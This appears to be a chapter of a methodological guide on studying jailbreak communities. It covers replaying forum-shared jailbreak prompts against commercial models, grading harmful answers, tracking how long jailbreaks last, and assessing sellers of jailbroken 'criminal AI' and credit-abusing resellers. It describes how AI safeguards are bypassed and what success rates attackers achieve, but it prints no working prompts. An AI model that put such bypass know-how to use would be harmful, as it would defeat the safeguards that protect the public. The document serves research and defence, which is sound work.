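Every gap described so far is tolerable if the investigator records it, because readers can then judge whether it matters for the claim. The record should list the venues, the dates on which the investigator collected from each, the exact search terms, the exclusion rules and how many threads each rule removed, and any venue that was closed, deleted or in a language the investigator couldn't read. It should also name the model versions that members were discussing, because a complaint from March 2025 that jailbreaks last only a few days is about the safeguards in place at that time.

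The end date of a sample deserves particular prominence. The Cambridge findings on jailbreaks come from data ending on 10 December 2025. The study states with confidence that there was no evidence of major structural disruption up to the end of that year, but allows that 2026 might be different. Anyone who cites it as evidence about a model released in 2026 is extrapolating.

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, and the number of matching threads rose from 97,895 to 175,290. If all the additional threads were new, the forums went from roughly 2,600 matching threads a month to about 11,000. Interest in AI might have surged, or the archive might have added forums or caught up on older posts. Readers could tell which only from a dated list of the archive's contents. For the close reading, the researchers coded 575 threads from the enlarged collection. The language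 model had picked 548 of them, so the other sampling methods added only 27 that it had not already picked.

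## Testing the jailbreaks that communities share

A forum sample contains members' opinions about safeguards and, more usefully, some of the prompts they say will defeat those safeguards. An investigator can test these prompts by replaying them. One success shows that a bypass exists. Showing how far a whole collection of jailbreaks would help an attacker takes much more work, and most published replays have left out something important.

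### Choosing what to run

People copy each other's jailbreaks and change a few words, so a raw collection contains many near-identical prompts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first large collection in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in open datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared a jailbreak only once and 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

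The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity into 131 families. They tested five prompts from each of 11 major families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two picked at random. Testing several versions is sensible because near-identical prompts may not work equally well, and because the provider is most likely to have seen the version that spread furthest.

Some of what people call jailbreaks isn't worth testing. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this dataset to build a benchmark for jailbreak detectors. Of the 2,674 items left after removing duplicates, they could confirm only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. They discarded 1,036 straight away, mostly long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content. Others were harmful questions with no jailbreak attached, or instructions for the reader. It was reasonable for Shen and colleagues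 to count these because they were studying what users labelled as jailbreaks. But someone who wants to know whether a safeguard would stop a malware author should sort the items first and report how many were universal.

### Running the prompts

Investigators should test the product that attackers use, with every layer of safeguards switched on. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), an Anthropic study of 28 jailbreaks, found that many almost never got past the company's deployed classifier for biological misuse. A test of the bare model would have missed that. Investigators should also use an ordinary account and log which layer stopped each attempt and when any warning or ban arrived. If the provider exempts a tester from bans, the results cover refusals and classifiers but not enforcement.

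Sending harmful requests usually breaks a provider's terms, so outside testers need permission or an official channel. Anthropic, for example, accepts reports of suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

One try per prompt isn't enough, because models choose their words partly at random. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

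1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, 90 tries give about a 60 per cent chance of at least one success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and also reports a direct test. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023. One try each produced no successes. With 100 tries each, half the requests yielded at least one answer that the grading model rated as useful. One of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the share at 42 per cent.

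A guarded product should resist jailbreaks better than Llama 2, partly because monitoring can limit the number of attempts. If a provider bans accounts after ten flagged requests, a prompt with a 1 per cent success rate has roughly a 10 per cent chance of working before the ban. After the ban, the attacker needs another account. Anyone reporting a success rate should therefore include the number of tries it is based on, and ideally how many tries an attacker could make before losing the account.

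The investigator also needs a control, which means asking the same system the same questions without the jailbreak. Shen and colleagues asked six models 30 questions in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted at the time, repeating each question five times with each prompt. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, answered 41.0 per cent of the questions with no jailbreak, 68.5 per cent with an average one and 99.8 per cent with the best. Without the control, the whole 68.5 per cent would seem to be due to the jailbreaks, although the model answered more than half that many questions without one.

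The average also combines subjects with very different results. On illegal activity, GPT-3.5 answered 5.3 per cent of questions without a jailbreak and an average of 51.7 per cent with one. On political lobbying, it answered 96.7 per cent without one and 89.6 per cent with one. Some of the jailbreaks had made the model play such a narrow character that it refused questions it would normally have answered.

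The control, a plain question, needs as many tries as the jailbreak. If an investigator runs the jailbreak 100 times but asks the plain question only once, the jailbreak could do better simply because it had more chances.

### Judging the answers

The easiest way to grade an answer is to check whether it contains a refusal, and this is badly misleading. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published claim that one jailbreak worked on GPT-4 43 per cent of the time, and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then paid people to score 1,361 answers for how far each one gave the attacker what they had asked for. On a scale from 0 to 1, a check for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average. Their own grader, StrongREJECT, was only 0.01 too high. It has a language model rate each answer and combines the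 ratings:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

The choice of grader can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues found that one family of attacks succeeded in 96.0 per cent of cases according to the refusal check, but in 2.7 per cent according to a grader following StrongREJECT's instructions. When they read one model's 50 answers, 31 merely restated the request. For a different attack, the StrongREJECT-style grader gave the higher figure, 37.3 per cent, while a trained classifier found no successes. The lower figure can't be assumed to be correct, so someone has to label a sample of the answers by hand to find out which grader is wrong.

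For dangerous subjects, that person should be an expert. StrongREJECT's scores reward answers that are specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects such as school mathematics, jailbroke them and marked the results. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

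JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy, and JailUtil is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. In one of the worst cases, a jailbreak cut a Llama model's accuracy on school maths problems by 91 per cent, from about 94 per cent to about 8 per cent. A test that only checks for refusals would have counted all the wrong answers as successes. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answers were.

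The method also suits outside testers, who may not want to collect working instructions for anything dangerous. In one version, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to mention harmful subjects, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 per cent of them. Testers can then measure a jailbreak's effect on the model using only these problems. The method is less suitable for a safeguard that can recognise the maths as harmless, because there may be no refusal to overcome.

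Until recently, these results gave some reason to expect poor answers from jailbroken models. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for much smaller ones. But Zhu and colleagues tested newer models and found that the tax was lower for more capable ones. On five biology and general science benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost only 7.7 per cent. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers, and the researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker might. They conclude that safety cases shouldn't assume that jailbreaks make a model much worse.

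That conclusion is easier to believe because it is inconvenient for the company that published it. The tests were multiple-choice, though, and jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment where the model had to act as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40 per cent. An investigator should still assume that a jailbroken frontier model gives good answers unless the grading shows otherwise.

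Even a correct answer may add nothing to what the attacker already has. To check, the investigator puts the same questions to weaker models, including open-weight ones, and asks the expert to grade all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. In one such comparison, Zhu and colleagues found that the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored the older Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every benchmark, so an attacker who already had Sonnet 4.5 would gain by jailbreaking the newer model. If a free open-weight model had matched the jailbroken one, the jailbreak would still have worked but would have been of little use to the attacker.

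### A replay of 198 community prompts

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) automated much of this process. Between January and May 2025 they collected 352 candidate jailbreaks from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums. They could parse 312 of them, and removing near-duplicates left 198. They rewrote each prompt in 71 standard ways and sent the results to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

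The models blocked 52.9 per cent of the attempts and produced harmful content in 2.0 per cent. Another 44.9 per cent of the replies went into a "neutral" category for partial compliance and ambiguous answers, and the remaining 0.2 per cent were technical errors. Success rates ranged from 0.6 per cent for GPT-4.5 to 4.1 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet, and varied with where the prompts came from:

| Source of prompts | Prompts | All models | Claude models | OpenAI models |
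|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Gasmi and colleagues advise organisations that deploy Claude to prioritise monitoring Discord, but the evidence for this is thin. They rate the differences between platforms as small, and their error margins look too narrow. For Discord prompts against Claude, they give a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent, which is about what one gets by treating some 30,000 runs as independent. But the runs all reuse the same 85 prompts, and another 85 from Discord might have done much better or worse.

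The neutral category is a bigger problem. If one in ten neutral replies contained something an attacker could use, the true success rate would be about 6.5 per cent, more than three times the headline figure. The team sorted clear cases by keyword and reviewed ambiguous ones by hand. Three annotators agreed fairly well on a sample of 2,000 neutral replies, but their agreement that a reply was ambiguous doesn't show whether it would help anyone.

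The published protocol also has no control in which each model receives the plain harmful request. This undermines the study's most striking claim, that Claude models became less secure as they became more capable. Claude 4 Sonnet gave neutral replies 59.0 per cent of the time, against 29.0 per cent for GPT-4.5. Without the control, we can't tell whether it was easier to jailbreak or just more likely to answer the milder requests in the collection.

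Running 198 prompts with 71 rewrites on nine models takes 126,522 runs, but the team reports 199,368 and attributes the excess to retries after technical failures. However, that total is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, which suggests that they ran all 312 parsed files, including duplicates. If so, the prompts that people reposted most counted several times in the averages.

The results cover models from early 2025, accessed through the API that developers use. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced those models, and the consumer apps may have had different safeguards. The 2.0 per cent is a historical result and does not show how often community jailbreaks work today.

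### Why the average misleads

Gasmi and colleagues also report success rates of 11.3 per cent for low-risk prompts and 16.9 per cent for moderate-risk ones, which can't be averages over the same runs as the 2.0 per cent. These rates come from 22,152 tests, which is 312 × 71. Most likely, each test tried one rewritten prompt on all nine models and counted as a success if the prompt worked on any of them. Nine independent tries at 2 per cent each would produce at least one success 16.6 per cent of the time. If so, both sets of figures could be correct, and the higher ones would matter more to an attacker who is willing to use any of the models.

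Attackers also choose among prompts, and a collection's average success rate doesn't show whether it contains one they can rely on. Suppose one prompt in a collection of 200 works 80 per cent of the time and the other 199 work 1.6 per cent of the time. The average is (0.80 + 199 × 0.016) / 200, or about 2 per cent. A collection in which every prompt works 2 per cent of the time has about the same average but no reliable prompt.

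Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, and most scored poorly. But when they took the best-scoring jailbreak for each question, the average rose to between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on all three models. That average represents an attacker who tries all 37 jailbreaks on every question and can recognise the best answer. A novice might be able to try them all but not tell which answer is best.

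However, picking the best result also selects for luck. If an investigator runs each of those 199 weak prompts five times, about 15 of them will succeed at least once by chance. To correct for this, the investigator can retest only the prompts that did well, using fresh questions. In 20 new runs, the strong prompt would succeed about 16 times and a typical weak one not at all. The investigator should report the second-round figures, along with the full spread of results from the first round.

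How easily an attacker could find the strong prompt also matters. If it tops a popular list, the average is irrelevant, because everyone will start with the prompt that works. A novice may lose several accounts before reaching it if no one has singled it out from the 199 that fail.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

A jailbreak that works today may stop working next week, so the investigator has to repeat the test at intervals. Shen and colleagues ran the same test on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. Success rates barely changed between the March and June versions. In the November version, the average success rate of prompts from the major families fell from 67.1 to 10.3 per cent, and the best prompt's rate fell from 99.7 to 47.7 per cent.

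Without a jailbreak, every version of the model answered about 41 per cent of the questions, so OpenAI hadn't made it stricter about the questions themselves. When the researchers combined jailbreaks that no longer worked with harmless questions such as 1 + 1, the November version still refused. They suspected an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks. Less popular jailbreaks lost less of their effectiveness. In a sample of 129 from the smaller families, the best still worked 86.7 per cent of the time. Retesting only famous jailbreaks would have overstated how well the new safeguard worked.

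Five of the prompts had worked more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. That is how long the post stayed up. Measuring how long the jailbreak worked requires dated tests, and the gap between tests limits the precision. If a prompt works on 1 March and fails on 1 April, it could have stopped working on any day in between. By late 2024, forum members were reporting that jailbreaks lasted a few days to a week, so monthly tests would be too infrequent to check those reports. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but left the retests for later.

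Collecting jailbreaks on a single day also makes them look more durable than they are. If people post 100-day and five-day jailbreaks at the same rate, about 20 times as many of the 100-day ones will be working on any given day. It's better to test new posts as they appear and measure how long each jailbreak lasts from its first post. Even then, it may have circulated privately for months before that.

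Piet and colleagues instead measured how quickly a detector trained on old jailbreaks goes out of date. They trained one on the first month of a dataset covering February to December 2023. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. When they retrained the detector each week on its own labels, with no new human ones, it missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000. They take this to mean that universal jailbreaks change slowly enough for a detector retrained this way to keep up.

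This may still fit what forum members say, because a prompt can stop working in a week and its replacement can look much like it. The dataset also probably understates the drift. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 prompts, which the researchers sampled according to votes on a single website. The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Once a provider deploys one, attackers see their prompts fail and have a reason to write different ones. The study supports frequent retraining, but it can't show how fast jailbreaks change when people are trying to evade the detector.

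Logs of real conversations have an advantage over posted prompts because they contain failed attempts as well as successful ones. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from public chatbot datasets and two hacking events. They found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats, by measures such as vocabulary and readability. In the one dataset that covered a long enough period to show trends, the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level, but the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and remained so, which the researchers attribute to updated models.

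Their conclusion that human jailbreaking has a practical ceiling goes further than their data allow. They counted a jailbreak as successful when software rated both the user's message and the reply as toxic. By that measure, an exchange of insults would count as a jailbreak, while a polite request for malware that got a polite, working answer would count as a normal conversation. Simple wording also doesn't show that a jailbreak was easy to find, since a short prompt may have taken weeks of failed attempts. The fall in toxicity is decent evidence that models became less abusive in 2023, but it is weak evidence about whether they became less useful to criminals.

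### Grading a confirmed find

When a jailbreak passes the replay test, the provider has to decide how urgent it is. One option is to use Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which followed the dispute over an alleged Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies (Quartz, 2026). Its four axes are capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, and a thorough replay yields evidence on all of them. Expert grading and the comparison with weaker models help measure capability gain. The range of tasks on which the jailbreak works shows its breadth. To assess ease of weaponization, the investigator can give the prompt to someone with little experience of language models and see how much help they need.

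The four scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if no quick fix exists, if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others, or if a single output is dangerous enough. The rule against lowering it stops a provider from reducing an inconvenient level after adding up the scores. It offers less protection against underscoring at the start, because somebody still has to judge the capability gain, and a zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0.

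The scale covers only cybersecurity, and Anthropic calls it an early draft. Its structure would suit other kinds of misuse, but the scoring would need changes. For example, the capability axis scores a jailbreak on whether it helps experts as well as novices, whereas in biology people often worry about what a novice could do.

Discoverability is the one axis that laboratory testing can't determine. A jailbreak scores zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential, but it gets the full score once it is public, even though the model hasn't changed. A provider that doesn't monitor where people share jailbreaks may keep treating one as secret after thousands of people have copied it. Finding a jailbreak on a public forum is enough to raise its score, but not finding it there can't confirm a low score with confidence, because it may still be circulating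 in a closed group. The record of a jailbreak should therefore include the date of the last search and the venues it covered.

Capability gain also changes with time, but it usually falls. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, ordinary scanners caught up with the jailbroken model. The ban on lowering a level applies within one assessment, so a new assessment can start from a new baseline. A jailbreak could become more severe when someone posts it and less severe when open-weight models catch up. An investigator who retests a jailbreak should also rerun the comparison with other models, using the best ones available that day.

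## Sellers' claims, prices and deliberate deception

An investigator can replay a jailbreak only if someone has posted the prompt. People who sell jailbreaks, or access to a model that supposedly answers anything, keep the prompt private and publish an advertisement, a few screenshots and a price. Any of these may be false, and so may the posts around them. Some sellers cheat their buyers, some forum members boast to gain status, and others mislead outsiders or keep quiet because they know researchers and police are reading. Chatbots now write some of the posts too, often just to make an account look active.

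These falsehoods bias the evidence in different directions, so being equally sceptical of everything doesn't correct for them. Fraudulent sellers and boasters make safeguards look weaker than they are, while skilled attackers who keep quiet make them look stronger. Machine-written posts can make any opinion look more common than it is.

### What sellers of "criminal AI" deliver

The most direct way to check a seller's claims is to buy the product, which Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried in 2023 for *Malla*. They searched nine underground markets and forums and found 25 advertisements for AI services aimed at criminals, covering 14 products. They also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where users build and share chatbots. The study's headline figure of 212 malicious services combines the two groups, but only the 14 products were for sale. The services the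 team could trace ran on eight models, mostly ordinary commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The team obtained nine of the 14 products, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically, and received nothing. With only ten purchases, three of which failed, the true rate of fraud could plausibly be anywhere between 7 and 65 per cent. BLACKHATGPT had the highest monthly price, at $199. Lin and colleagues still use that price to argue that AI services undercut traditional malware, such as a worm on sale for $399, but the comparison means little if buyers got nothing for their $199.

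Their records suggest some warning signs. The team obtained all three products that came with a free trial copy, but only six of the 11 that didn't. Nobody had reported a scam on the sales pages themselves, but members complained on other pages of scams involving four of the 14 products, WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD. An investigator should therefore search for a seller's name beyond the seller's own thread, including on other forums. Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, a report that the login-software company published in August 2026, describes a seller who charged $40 for an account with an AI video service and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership when the free trial ended. The seller had a history of defrauding customers and had been banned from BreachForums.

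An advertisement that stays up for months isn't good evidence that the product works. Of the 25 advertisements that Lin and colleagues found, 24 were still online in March 2024, but only four of the nine products they had obtained were still running. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the older models behind them, not because of safeguards. One seller had posted 11 of the 25 advertisements, so counting accounts is again better than counting posts.

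Buying from criminals needs legal and ethical clearance. Lin and colleagues had approval from their university's review board, always asked for a free copy before buying, and did not try to identify the sellers.

### Which model the buyer is really using

Even a working product may provide no evidence about the safeguard in question. In 2024, people who said they had developed a much-publicised criminal chatbot posted a statement on one of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. They complained about the press coverage and wrote that the product was only an unrestricted ChatGPT and ran on the open-weight model GPT-J 6B. They also said people could get equal or better results by using a well-known jailbreak on the real ChatGPT.

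There are reasons to doubt the statement. GPT-J 6B and ChatGPT are different models from different organisations, so the product can't have been both. Hughes and colleagues say only that the posters claimed to be the developers. The posters also wanted less attention, so they had reason to make the product sound dull. But more critical forum members had already reached the same conclusion, and Lin and colleagues found similar products when they inspected source code and network traffic. BadGPT and XXXGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models, and FreedomGPT seems to have run a modified version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2.

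Whether a criminal chatbot is evidence that a safeguard failed depends on which model it uses. If it runs on an open-weight model, the seller hasn't bypassed any provider's safeguards, however harmful the output. If it passes requests to a commercial model and returns working malware, the seller has a jailbreak that worked on that model when the product was tested.

Poison Claude, a reseller that Okta examined, shows how a service can use a commercial model without a jailbreak. According to its advertisements, the operator collects cloud accounts that come with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new customers. The service forwards each customer's prompt to one of Anthropic's Claude models through one of these accounts and returns the answer. Customers pay 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. This is evidence that somebody can get past sign-up checks cheaply and in bulk, but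 it doesn't show whether the models refuse harmful requests.

A reseller can also read every prompt, because its service has to handle the text to forward it. People with the most to hide therefore have a good reason to avoid resellers, so a reseller's customers may not resemble the attackers a provider worries about most.

Customers also can't easily tell which model is answering. Okta warns that some resellers advertise a frontier model and deliver a cheaper one. Another service, Ecomagent, published a sample response containing an identifier that pointed to Google's cloud platform, but the identifier didn't appear in any response when Okta tested the service. The operator may simply have changed suppliers. An investigator could check whether a reseller has substituted a weaker model by putting the same difficult, harmless questions to the reseller and to the genuine model and comparing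 their scores.

Okta also found a status page that Poison Claude's operators had left exposed. It listed 881 users, 872 of them active. These figures are more credible than a number in an advertisement, since the operators apparently didn't mean to publish them. But it's hard to believe that 99 per cent of the accounts were in use, so "active" may just mean that the operators hadn't closed them.

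Most sellers' claims never get this much scrutiny. Sophos' *AI in the underground* (2026) describes products on criminal markets, including Apex AI, which supposedly writes malware, and Leak Bazaar, which supposedly uses machine learning to sort stolen corporate data. Sophos says that many of the claims it saw have not been validated, and that it chose its examples to show the variety of products. Researchers who categorize such posts should label the claims "untested", because calling them false would also be a guess.

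Praise from other members is a poor substitute for testing the product. Sophos saw two sellers of AI access, both new to the markets, collect endorsements quickly. Early praise may come from people who have barely used the product, or from the seller's own spare accounts. A long record is better evidence. The member who announced Leak Bazaar had written more than 400 posts over four years and received over 600 positive reactions, so they had a reputation to lose, though they had earned it before the AI product existed.

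### Boasts and filler

People who boast on forums want status, and they can get it without selling anything. A boast about a jailbreak typically includes a screenshot but no prompt, model version or mention of failed attempts. Such boasts also tend to follow the news. Sophos describes a forum administrator's post about an attacker who had used Claude against Mexican government networks. The administrator's position gave the story credibility and started a long discussion. Analysts can check a claim by tracing it back to the first person who says they did it themselves, then looking for an unconnected person who says they repeated it.

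Replies can also help readers judge a claim, though they have their own bias. In one thread that Hughes and colleagues quote in altered form, a member explained how to use the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to disguise malware. The member wrote that the result should get past Windows Defender, but didn't say that it had. Another member replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could do a day's work in an hour. The reply is a reason to doubt the method, but members may also mock beginners to look experienced, so only a test would show whether the method works.

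Some exaggeration is sincere. Hughes and colleagues point out that people are very bad at judging their own productivity, and cite an early 2025 experiment in which software developers expected AI tools to speed them up but took 19 per cent longer with them. A forum member who writes that a jailbroken chatbot has transformed their work may likewise believe it. Finished tools, dated sales or a before-and-after comparison would be much better evidence than the member's impression.

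Machine-written filler is a newer problem. Hughes and colleagues found members using chatbots to farm reputation, often by posting long bulleted explanations of basic security concepts. Some forum owners had also set up chatbots that expanded on news bulletins. Ordinary members often objected, and the researchers saw signs that one forum was banning accounts that criticised its owner too much. If so, the remaining comments would make its members look happier with the chatbot than they were.

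The signs of filler are general advice, no first-hand detail, and the same structure repeated across many posts. AI-writing detectors are not a reliable check, as DarkBot's low scores showed. Authorship also matters less than content, since a Russian speaker may use a chatbot to translate a genuine finding and a person can write filler by hand. It is more useful to check whether the post contains a claim readers could test or information that wasn't already in the press. If it contains neither, the investigator can leave it out of the count and report how many posts this rule removed.

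### People who know they are being watched

Criminals know that outsiders read their forums. *The Groove Ransomware Gang Was a Hoax* (Krebs, 2021) quotes an executive at the intelligence company Flashpoint who says that criminals clearly read press releases and Twitter posts about themselves. Sophos has described ransomware gangs that publish their own press releases and try to recruit English-speaking writers. Some people also invent events for researchers to find.

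Groove is a well-documented example of deliberate deception. In October 2021, this supposed ransomware gang urged its rivals to stop competing and attack the US public sector together. Flashpoint reported that the person behind its blog announced shortly afterwards that there was no gang, and claimed to have written every post alone to see whether they could manipulate the Western media. That confession may also have been false. Krebs on Security (2021) also reported that the intelligence firm Intel 471 thought it more likely that the person had tried to start a real ransomware group and failed. CyberScoop couldn't immediately verify the confession.

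A second hoax was much easier to check. In August 2025, a Telegram channel in Europol's name offered up to $50,000 for information about two administrators of the Qilin ransomware gang. SecurityWeek's *Europol Says Qilin Ransomware Reward Fake* reports that several news sites repeated the offer before Europol disowned it. SC Media UK's *Europol* article reports that the channel was created on 16 August and that its operator later admitted the aim was to troll researchers and journalists. Checking the channel's age or asking Europol would have raised doubts.

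Neither hoax concerned AI safeguards. Hughes and colleagues, Sophos and Okta report no planted claims about safeguards, but none of them was looking for any. The hoaxes show that people will deceive researchers for amusement, so an investigator can't rule out a planted claim just because nobody would profit from it.

There is more direct evidence that sellers withhold information about AI products. When Lin and colleagues asked the seller of DarkBERT about its capabilities and performance, the seller became alarmed and refused to deal with them. Other sellers also suspected them of being "white hats" (security researchers). A refusal doesn't show whether the product exists, because a seller with a real product might fear exposure and a fraudster might be unable to answer the questions. Members had accused DarkBERT's seller of fraud.

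False claims that a jailbreak works are easier to catch than false complaints that nothing works any more. If somebody announces a jailbreak and supplies the prompt, an investigator can replay it to test the claim. Without the prompt, the claim is no better than a boast. If skilled members falsely complain in the hope that the provider will relax, there is no prompt to test, so an investigator has to compare the complaint with evidence that the members don't control, such as a red team's recent results or the provider's own logs. Intel 471 did something similar with Groove, ignoring the confession's account of events and looking at which servers the operation shared with others and whom it had attacked.

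A post that seems written for outsiders may be planted. It may appear in a public channel in fluent English, make a claim that would suit a headline, and come from an account with little history. None of these signs is conclusive, because an excited beginner's post can have all of them.

### What a price can measure

Prices might be evidence about jailbreaks that nobody posts. If a provider's safeguards make working jailbreaks scarcer and demand stays the same, the price should rise.

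Hughes and colleagues suggest using prices in this way for illicit services that make nude images of real people. If a popular model produced such images on request, few people would pay for them, so a paid market suggests that safeguards are at least somewhat successful. Tracking prices over time could show whether the safeguards were getting stronger or weaker. This is only a proposal, and the study's example is a single advertisement from 2023, which offered one picture for $1 or 50 for $40.

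The seller in that advertisement also claimed to have built the AI with three partners. If that was true, safeguards on mainstream models affected the price only indirectly, by denying customers a free alternative. In early 2026, Grok, the model built into the social network X, began producing sexualised images of real people with very few restrictions. If prices track safeguards, as proposed, paid services should have become cheaper then. Hughes and colleagues don't report whether they did.

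Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the least that anyone could expect to spend on finding and exploiting a flaw in it. Cryptographers already reasoned this way. If breaking a system costs at least $1,000, it can protect $100 from a thief who only wants money.

Schechter explains how to use rewards to find upper and lower limits on the cost of breaking a safeguard. If a company pays $5,000 for a working jailbreak, a criminal could have bought it from the same person for the same sum, so the cost is at most $5,000. To set a lower limit, the provider offers $5,000 for every new jailbreak and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than $5,000 would have claimed the reward, so the cost is now at least that much. The lower limit holds only if enough skilled people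 know about the offer and are willing to deal with the provider. Schechter also suggests starting with a small reward and raising it until somebody responds, to avoid overpaying.

An advertised price on a forum sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the cost of getting a working jailbreak. A seller asking $5,000 may not have one, so the true cost could be higher, and someone else may be giving one away, so it could be lower. If an investigator buys the jailbreak and confirms that it works, the price they paid is an upper limit.

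Schechter's measure is also hard to apply to jailbreaks because his $1,000 example assumes that the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts, but people can reuse and copy a universal jailbreak. Suppose one takes $5,000 worth of work to find, and the finder sells it to 200 people for $25 each. The cost to break is $5,000, but each buyer pays only $25. The $25 matters when judging whether a novice can afford a bypass. To judge how hard the safeguard is to defeat in the first place, we need the $5,000 figure, which buyers can't see from the advertised price.

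### How fraud distorts prices

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a 2009 Microsoft Research paper by Herley and Florêncio, explains why advertised prices on criminal markets can mislead. It examines chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers. Cheats, known as rippers, were widespread, and a buyer couldn't tell in advance who was honest. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's analysis of used cars.

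Akerlof's argument can be illustrated with goods whose quality, q, varies evenly from 0 to 1. A seller will accept any price above q, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5q. If buyers could see the quality, every good would sell. If they can't see it and the going price is p, only sellers whose goods have quality below p will offer them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer will therefore pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than p, so nobody buys at any price.

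Real criminal markets survive, but Herley and Florêncio argue that fraud acts like a tax on each deal. In their example, card numbers sell for $3.50, a genuine number earns the buyer $35, and buyers insist on doubling their money. If f is the fraction of numbers that are worthless, then

35 × (1 − f) = 7

which gives f = 0.8. Four in five of the numbers on sale are worthless, even though the market has a settled price. The result is very sensitive to the profit that buyers demand. If they wanted five times their money, the same $3.50 would imply that only half the numbers were worthless.

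Criminals can avoid this tax by dealing repeatedly with partners who have delivered before. Herley and Florêncio conclude that the profitable trade happens within such groups, while beginners, cheats and people selling goods they can't use themselves remain in the open channels. Averages of advertised prices are probably also too high, because they include high asking prices from sellers who sell nothing. Accusations of fraud need checking too, since a cheat can profit by slandering an honest rival.

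This argument applies to some AI services more than others. A chatbot is easier to inspect than a card number, because buyers can ask it their own questions during a free trial. But they can't see how long the jailbreak behind it will last, or how many other people are using it, which affects how likely the provider is to notice. Some forums also have arbitration sections, whereas buyers on the old chat channels had no way to get a refund. Advertised prices are therefore probably more informative for a monthly subscription with a free trial than for a secret prompt sold once for a large sum.

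### One price rise, three explanations

Suppose that at a price of P dollars, 100 − P people each month want to buy working access to a jailbroken model. Ten honest sellers can each supply four customers. They sell 40 subscriptions at $60, because that is the price at which exactly 40 people want one. The market could then change in several ways:

| What changes | Price | Payments a month | Buyers who get working access |
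|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 | 40 | 40 |
| Better safeguards halve what each seller can supply | $80 | 20 | 20 |
| Twenty more people want access at every price | $80 | 40 | 40 |
| Five honest sellers leave | $80 | 20 | 20 |
| Five honest sellers start cheating, and buyers can't tell which | $30 | 40 | 20 |

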